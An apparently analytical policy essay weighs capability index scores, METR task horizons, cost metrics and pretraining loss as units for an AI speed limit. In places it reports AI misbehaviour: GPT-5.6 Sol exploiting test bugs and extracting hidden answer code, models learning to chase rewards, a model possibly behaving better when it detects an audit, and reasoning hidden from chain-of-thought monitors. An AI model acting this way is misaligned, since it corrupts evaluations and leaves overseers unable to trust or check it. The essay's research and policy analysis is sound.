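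The assessment was slow relative to the models' progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which discusses METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, Anthropic's best models gained about 6 points during the 11 weeks METR spent measuring them.

### Acceleration, a jump or a late arrival

METR's data come from few models, and others have fitted different trend lines to them. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rose faster than before. Allowing for such a jump reduces the increase in slope to a factor of about 1.6. METR also considered a jump, but thought a lasting change more likely because of scores from newer, unreleased models.

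The answer depends partly on which models an observer knows about. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single step and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 and made that account much harder to defend. METR also knew when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A pacing rule should probably use those dates, so that a company gains nothing by timing its releases.

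Another objection is that Anthropic was just late to the same acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration in ECI happened at OpenAI, with no sign of it at Anthropic. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If the frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving at four times its original rate, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the second break shouldn't be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

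This fits the lower figure of 1.4 times that METR found when it included other developers. METR says that figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and its claim that AI now accounts for most of the speedup depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The objection is strong against the published data, but outsiders cannot tell how well it would hold up against the redacted evidence.

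Regulators don't need to settle the cause to set a speed limit, but, as with compute, they have to specify whose progress it limits. If Anthropic was catching up, a limit on each company's yearly gain would have penalized it even though the best score in the industry rose at its usual rate.

### How the tests shape the index

The distance between two scores in index points depends on the logistic curve, which statisticians use largely by convention. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis, who raises this objection in the essay on the missing y-axis, considers it fairly minor. The models' ranks alone have a correlation of about 0.97 with the index, so ignoring the spacing hardly changes the long-run picture. The choice of curve mostly affects small gaps between neighboring models, but a yearly limit would often depend on those gaps.

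Lewis worries more that the tests change along with the models. If AI were accelerating while each new generation of tests covered a wider range of ability, scores could still climb at a steady rate. The slope *α* is supposed to correct for this, but this works only if scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark. Without that assumption, we can use the scores only to rank the models.

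In the index's defense, Ho and colleagues found that its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. That supports using one number to summarize the scores, but a differently spaced index could predict them just as well. dprkay raises the possibility that indices of this kind are biased toward straight-line trends. Such a bias would be dangerous in a pacing rule, because companies could stay within a limit on yearly gains while the progress that people care about was speeding up.

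Saturation makes the index less reliable at the top of the range, where a pacing rule would apply. Suppose the only informative benchmark left has a slope of 2. A model that scores 99% on it is then 0.35 units ahead of one that scores 98%, which is about 7 points on the index, or half a year of recent progress. A few badly written questions could produce that difference. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. New, harder benchmarks help, but very few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult such tests are.

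Companies also train with particular tests in mind. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects which company looks fastest. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, which could change the index even if every model's answers stayed the same.

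A regulator could make this harder to exploit by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. An index allows for that because it can estimate a model's capability from only some of the benchmarks. But the company would then find it harder to predict whether a model would exceed the limit. In practice, the rule would restrict the release or internal use of a finished model, and the company might have to shelve a model it had already paid to train.

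### Ten points at work

A ten-point rise is slightly smaller than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Someone who used both models would probably notice the improvement, but an employer needs to know whether a model can do a particular job to the required standard.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

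Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index. When Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard for employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A rule based on the index would treat the two models as equal, but an employer choosing between them would see a large difference. The test covers only one organization's work, which limits how far the results generalize, but an employer would make this kind of comparison before changing whom it hires.

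Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows the same mismatch. It was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, which Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the general skills that raise an index score. If so, a limit on the index would have missed an advance in the skill that speeds up AI research.

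Two of the Claude models in Epoch's test reached a contractor's level at one task, analyzing a data center. A contractor who does that work could lose it to a model that gained only a point or two, if that gain took it past the required standard. In other kinds of work, a model could gain ten points and still not be good enough to replace anyone. The number of jobs affected by a ten-point rise depends on how many kinds of work have standards just above what current models can do, which the index doesn't measure.

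The index is even less closely tied to what happens in courts. A better model might invent fewer citations, or it might lead more people to file lawsuits without a lawyer. A judge would notice either change in the caseload, but a ten-point rise in the index could accompany either one.

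## The length of task an AI can complete

Almost everyone has a sense of what an hour's work is, but a point on a capability index means little to anyone who doesn't study AI. METR, which assessed the speed of progress at Anthropic, also measures models by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time the task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the task horizon. It explains that AI agents find longer tasks harder because they struggle to string many steps together, though they often know how to do each one.

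### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, restate it as a statistical model. It has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The version from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
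2. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, typically in about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's value.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*), where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles.
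5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks at each of seven lengths:

| Task length for a person | Tasks completed, out of ten | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 81% |
| 2 hours | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 32% |
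| 16 hours | 2 | 19% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 10% |

The best fit has *b* ≈ 0.73. The 50% horizon is 4 hours and the 80% horizon is about 65 minutes.

AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. The model's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

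### From minutes to a work week

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the start of 2026, was about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

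The growth itself has sped up:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two middle rows come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last row comes from Faisal. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but growth hasn't slowed so far.

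Even people who work on these measurements have guessed too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she had raised that prediction to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The work-week figure falls between the two predictions, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

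METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, relatively few of the tasks were beyond those models. Opus 4.6 then at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Because there were so few failures to fit a curve to, the 95% confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

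Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert lists the horizons that result:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure,
- about 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating,
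- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Under a pacing rule, the company would naturally argue for the first.

The longer tasks in the November update should help for a while, but at the current pace a suite that can measure horizons up to 400 hours would be out of date about a year after one that stops at 40. Longer tasks also cost more to time, because someone has to spend weeks on each attempt. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

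### A minimum doubling time

A speed limit in this unit could read: "The longest 50% horizon of any model in use may not double in less than 12 months." If *h*₀ is the longest horizon when the law takes effect and *T* is the minimum doubling time, the ceiling after time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Starting from a 40-hour work week, and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, the limit would make a large difference:

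| Years after the law takes effect | At today's pace | With a 12-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 hours, or ten weeks | 80 hours, or two weeks |
| 2 | 4,000 hours, or two years | 160 hours, or about a month |
| 3 | 40,000 hours, or 20 years | 320 hours, or about two months |

A legislator can understand this table without knowing how AI works, which isn't true of a limit in FLOP or index points.

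A limit on doubling time is also less sensitive to errors in the human times than a fixed threshold is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for such errors. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but it would hardly affect the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. At today's pace, the same error would make a fixed threshold take effect about four months early or late. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would bias the doubling time too.

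The trend is robust because it is based on many models, but a regulator has to rule on one model at a time. Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 293 minutes. Even if that figure were exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 would put its horizon anywhere from 1.1 to 13.5 times as long, so nobody could have proved in court that the horizon had doubled.

Slow measurement is less of a problem. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, but the best horizon grows by only about 9% in two weeks.

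### An hour of whose work?

Few statistics about AI have had as much political effect as METR's horizon chart. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR warns against this reading.

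METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals it hires who are new to the project, as a freelancer might be. On tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as these newcomers. An eight-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee less than an hour.

The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

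The November update tested some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rule that counts only checkable tasks would miss progress in this kind of work, which may matter more to whether AI can direct its own research.

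A 50% success rate is also far below what an employer needs to hand over a job. Suppose a company gives an AI tasks that take an employee four hours, and the employee redoes the half that fail. If checking each result takes one hour, the employee spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours per task, a quarter less than without the AI. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to four hours and the AI saves no time.

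The 80% horizon is closer to what employers want, but many jobs need much higher reliability. In the example with seven task lengths, the curve reaches 99% at only about three minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons on METR's scale, at 80% success, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from capability index scores, not from METR's tests, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Cotra points to cases where measured horizons underestimated what agents could do. On a few extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, agents have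 done work that would take a person weeks or months, far beyond their measured horizons at the time.

A limit on the length of task an AI can complete would give employers and workers only a rough idea of what to expect. While that length rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers found that AI's effect on their productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

### Hours or doublings

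Horizons measured in hours are on a ratio scale, so one can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Lewis illustrates this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* with the two Claude models. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for the later model, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

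Lewis admits that this may be unfair, since the same update adds only about 40% of the earlier total on the 80% horizon. But the problem doesn't depend on one noisy measurement. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than the entire earlier total, and with exponential growth this happens repeatedly.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student might need an hour to answer an exam question that would take an amateur weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at math. If task length grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress by AI will look exponential when we measure it in the hours people need. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about six percentage points higher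 on the whole set of tasks.

This is a strong objection to a limit of 20 more hours a year, for example, which would be very loose for a model with a one-hour horizon and very strict for one with a 1,000-hour horizon. It is a weaker objection to a minimum doubling time, because counting in doublings turns the exponential back into equal steps. In effect, a 12-month minimum would cap gains on METR's tests at about six points a year. The drafter would then be limiting a benchmark score expressed in more familiar units, and as with other benchmark scores, six points may not always represent the same amount of progress.

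Tenfold increases in the length of task an AI can complete probably don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed that range long ago, but nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks.

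Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, but teams routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are made up of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Limiting AI to 80-hour tasks would then restrain it very little. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring a task by the time a large team would need, which would correct for work that is easy to share.

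### Counting what the AI costs

A horizon measures a task by the time a person needs, and leaves out how much computation the AI uses. The result therefore depends partly on how much computation the tester allows. In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute capped models at 2.5 million tokens because they succeeded so often without the cap that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

In July 2026 METR reviewed metrics that compare what a person and an AI achieve for the same money. It described a common pattern in which AI does better on small budgets and people do better on large ones. For example, a person who spends *x* thousand dollars on a problem might score *x*, while an AI with the same budget scores 2√*x*.

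| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the AI does at least as well as a person | $4,000 |
| Expenditure saving | The most money that using the AI saves compared with paying a person for the same result | $1,000 |
| Relative cost | The person's cost of reaching a given score, divided by the AI's | 2 at a score of 2; 4 at a score of 1 |

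The expenditure horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and has no finite value if the AI does better at every budget. Relative cost still works in that case, but it usually varies with the score.

These metrics match an employer's decision more closely than task length does, but they make the rule depend on prices. If the AI's price halves, its expenditure horizon in the example doubles to $8,000 with no change in the model, so a speed limit in this unit would count a price cut as progress. A company could also stay within the limit by charging customers more while running the same model at cost for its own research.

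### What slower compute would do to horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how slower growth in compute would affect horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a model from November 2025. It makes four main assumptions:

- A model's horizon depends only on its effective compute.
- Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. Extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference.
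- Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.
- Companies divide their research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions.

The horizon's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, multiplied by how sensitive horizons are to effective compute. Eventually, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Both terms then depend on how fast compute grows, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

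To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, with some leveling off at the top. The researchers consider this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

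The same proportion can convert a limit on horizons into a limit on compute. If compute now grows fourfold a year and horizons grow tenfold, lengthening the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 to 12 months would require limiting compute growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

Horizons have already grown faster than the model forecast, however. A one-month horizon is about two doublings from a work week, so at today's pace AI would reach it around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the model expected even without a slowdown. Horizons no longer grow at the constant rate the model assumes. The model also assumes that AI researchers do not speed up the search for algorithms, but METR believes this is now happening at Anthropic. If METR is right, a limit on compute growth would probably slow the growth of horizons by less than the model predicts.

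## Pretraining loss

Index scores and task horizons come from finished models. A laboratory can measure pretraining loss earlier, when a model has learned to predict text but hasn't had the later training that makes it useful. A rule written in this unit could therefore take effect before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind in November 2026, and his counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with three objections.

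### Predicting one token

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate":

- If the probability was 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61.
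- If it was 40%, the loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92.
- If it was 100%, the loss is 0.

A tester repeats this for every token in a text that the model did not see in training, and averages the results:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. A model that gives 90%, 50% and 20% to three successive tokens has a loss of (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 ≈ 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, which means that the model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same number as the loss.

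A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. A computer can store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and in two bits if the model gave it 25%, so better predictions make the compressed text smaller. Loss on a fixed text is measured on a ratio scale, because half the loss means half the storage. No model can reach zero loss, since writers are never completely predictable.

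### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a huge amount of text. If so, loss measures the source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure only some of the results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists other advantages that Pachocki sees. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Laboratories can also measure it before reinforcement learning (RL), which may carry its own risks.

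Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, even though competitors can see from them where the company stands. The table lists some of these losses, along with the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
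| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But so far, people have been able to match abilities to levels of loss only in hindsight. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

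Pachocki nevertheless expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) reprints in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. At that level a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%, though there is no reason to think that figure is special. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Models at that level should also detect tests more often, and today's main methods of auditing their behavior should work less well.

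Under the proposed remedy, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and look for holes in the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first uses them. They would also adopt "common limits", set in perplexity and other measures, and promise to stop at each one until research on understanding and monitoring AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

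These limits are thresholds, so a company could go from its present loss to just short of the first one in a single training run.

### One limit for several companies

A limit that several companies share requires a measure that is comparable across them, and per-token loss is not. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token.

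Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.2 per token, and the one that splits it into 150 has an average of 0.8. A common limit of 0.9 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard. Davidmanheim still objects that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them.

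Choosing the text is a harder problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that each company measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. A regulator would need to find a shared text that no company had trained on and keep it secret.

### Why loss began to fall faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the unreleased model. The factor depends on how one fits the trend. METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*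 (2026), a Swedish news report.

The change greatly shortens the time left. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window in about two and a half months at the new rate and leave it at the lower end after four. At the old rate, it would take almost a year and a half to enter the window.

One possible explanation is that AI has started to speed up pretraining research. Another is that OpenAI was catching up, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) treats as the default explanation until someone refutes it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. After fixing the problem, it applied two years of ordinary human research at once in a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, and used the computing power it had accumulated for several larger runs. If gw is right, it makes more sense to average the improvement over the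 whole period. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

Anthropic's figures give this account some support. 机器之心 reports that loss fell 19%, from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026. OpenAI's loss also fell 19% between GPT-4o and its unreleased model, over almost the same period. The percentage fall doesn't depend on how finely a company splits its text, but the two companies used different texts, so the match could be partly luck. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though METR considers this speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before then.

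The break could also be a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects one, that OpenAI admits its test text is small, and that the figures may not account for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came two years too early to explain the break.

Whatever caused the break in early 2026, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows it. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output, for example to reason at length, and benchmarks usually let them write as much as they need. If OpenAI's models improved mostly in this skill until 2025 and mostly in raw prediction since, their index scores could rise steadily while their loss first stayed flat and then fell sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis,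 in a research note that had less review than its reports.

### Kaplan's first objection

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and thinks it reflects a model's capability much better than training compute does, but objects to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what a model gains from RL. The table compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are on different scales.

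| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. OpenAI (2025) credited RL when it released o3, saying it had increased RL compute tenfold and still saw clear gains.

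A limit on how fast loss may fall would have failed in the same way. Under a law that capped the fall at 0.03 a year, OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o3, a gain of 22 index points, using less than a tenth of one year's allowance. The same law would have forbidden about four-fifths of the fall that METR measured in 2026, when the indices showed nothing unusual.

The ratio between changes in the two measures varies across other Claude models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the other measure rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much, but the other measure rose by only 2 points.

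Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI laws then in preparation assumed better AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Pretraining loss reflects better pretraining algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, but both measures miss gains from reasoning.

### Gaming the number and moving to RL

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. According to 机器之心, it could change how it winds down pretraining, train the model on goals besides predicting the next token, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to make the model weaker after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its index score, by contrast, a company has to make its product worse or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie.

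That contrast is slightly overstated, since a company can also train a model to do badly on tests. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible metrics, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging it on a known text would be trivial. A regulator enforcing a legal limit should particularly worry about deliberate sabotage.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with much more intense RL. They might also slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this route could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, mentions evidence that faulty environments contributed to some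 recent incidents.

Kaplan also offers data from four models that went through later training at about the same time. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior, the models with stronger pretraining did better:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10.
- Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

This is weak evidence for the objection. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. The scores also don't compare a small model that had a lot of RL with a large model that had little, which is the choice a limit would create.

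OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found more tasks that models could do this way as loss fell, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But Kaplan replies that the AI systems that monitor other models will get stronger too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and a limit on loss alone would reduce one at the risk of increasing the other.

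### What Kaplan would measure

Mowshowitz had complained on November 30 that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a concrete metric. Kaplan's reply, published four days later, names several. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also track

- general capability after all training, using an index such as ECI,
- the ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose,
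- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would test the strongest unreleased models. A company would also wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. According to oaoage, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

The two proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki had already written that the limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", and had left open both the first limit and the milestone for passing it. OpenAI employees added that this was not yet a specific proposal. The remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Pachocki would build the limits around loss and add other measures, while Kaplan would rely mainly on the finished model and use loss to anticipate what is coming.

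In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman rejects both approaches because either would let unused algorithms build up into a software overhang. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute used for research. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises a similar problem with limits on pretraining.

### Loss as an early warning

Loss means almost nothing outside a laboratory. The fall from 0.761 to 0.732 means that OpenAI's unreleased model typically gives the correct token a probability of 48.1%, up from 46.7%. Nobody knows how to translate that increase into effects on jobs, lawsuits or accidents. A voter who understands what it means for AI to finish a week's work would not know whether a loss of 0.7 was alarming.

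A regulator who watched only loss would also have missed changes that people did notice. Loss barely moved at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the task horizon measured by METR rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than 2 hours for GPT-5. The break in the capability index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in task horizons, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024, both came in the middle of this period.

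An early warning has to arrive early, and the people who receive it have to know what to do, but it doesn't have to mean anything to the public. Pretraining loss can provide that warning fairly early. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, before it released Fable 5.2, whose loss is 0.237. An agency with access to these figures could have known that a stronger generation of models was coming while the public was still using the previous one.

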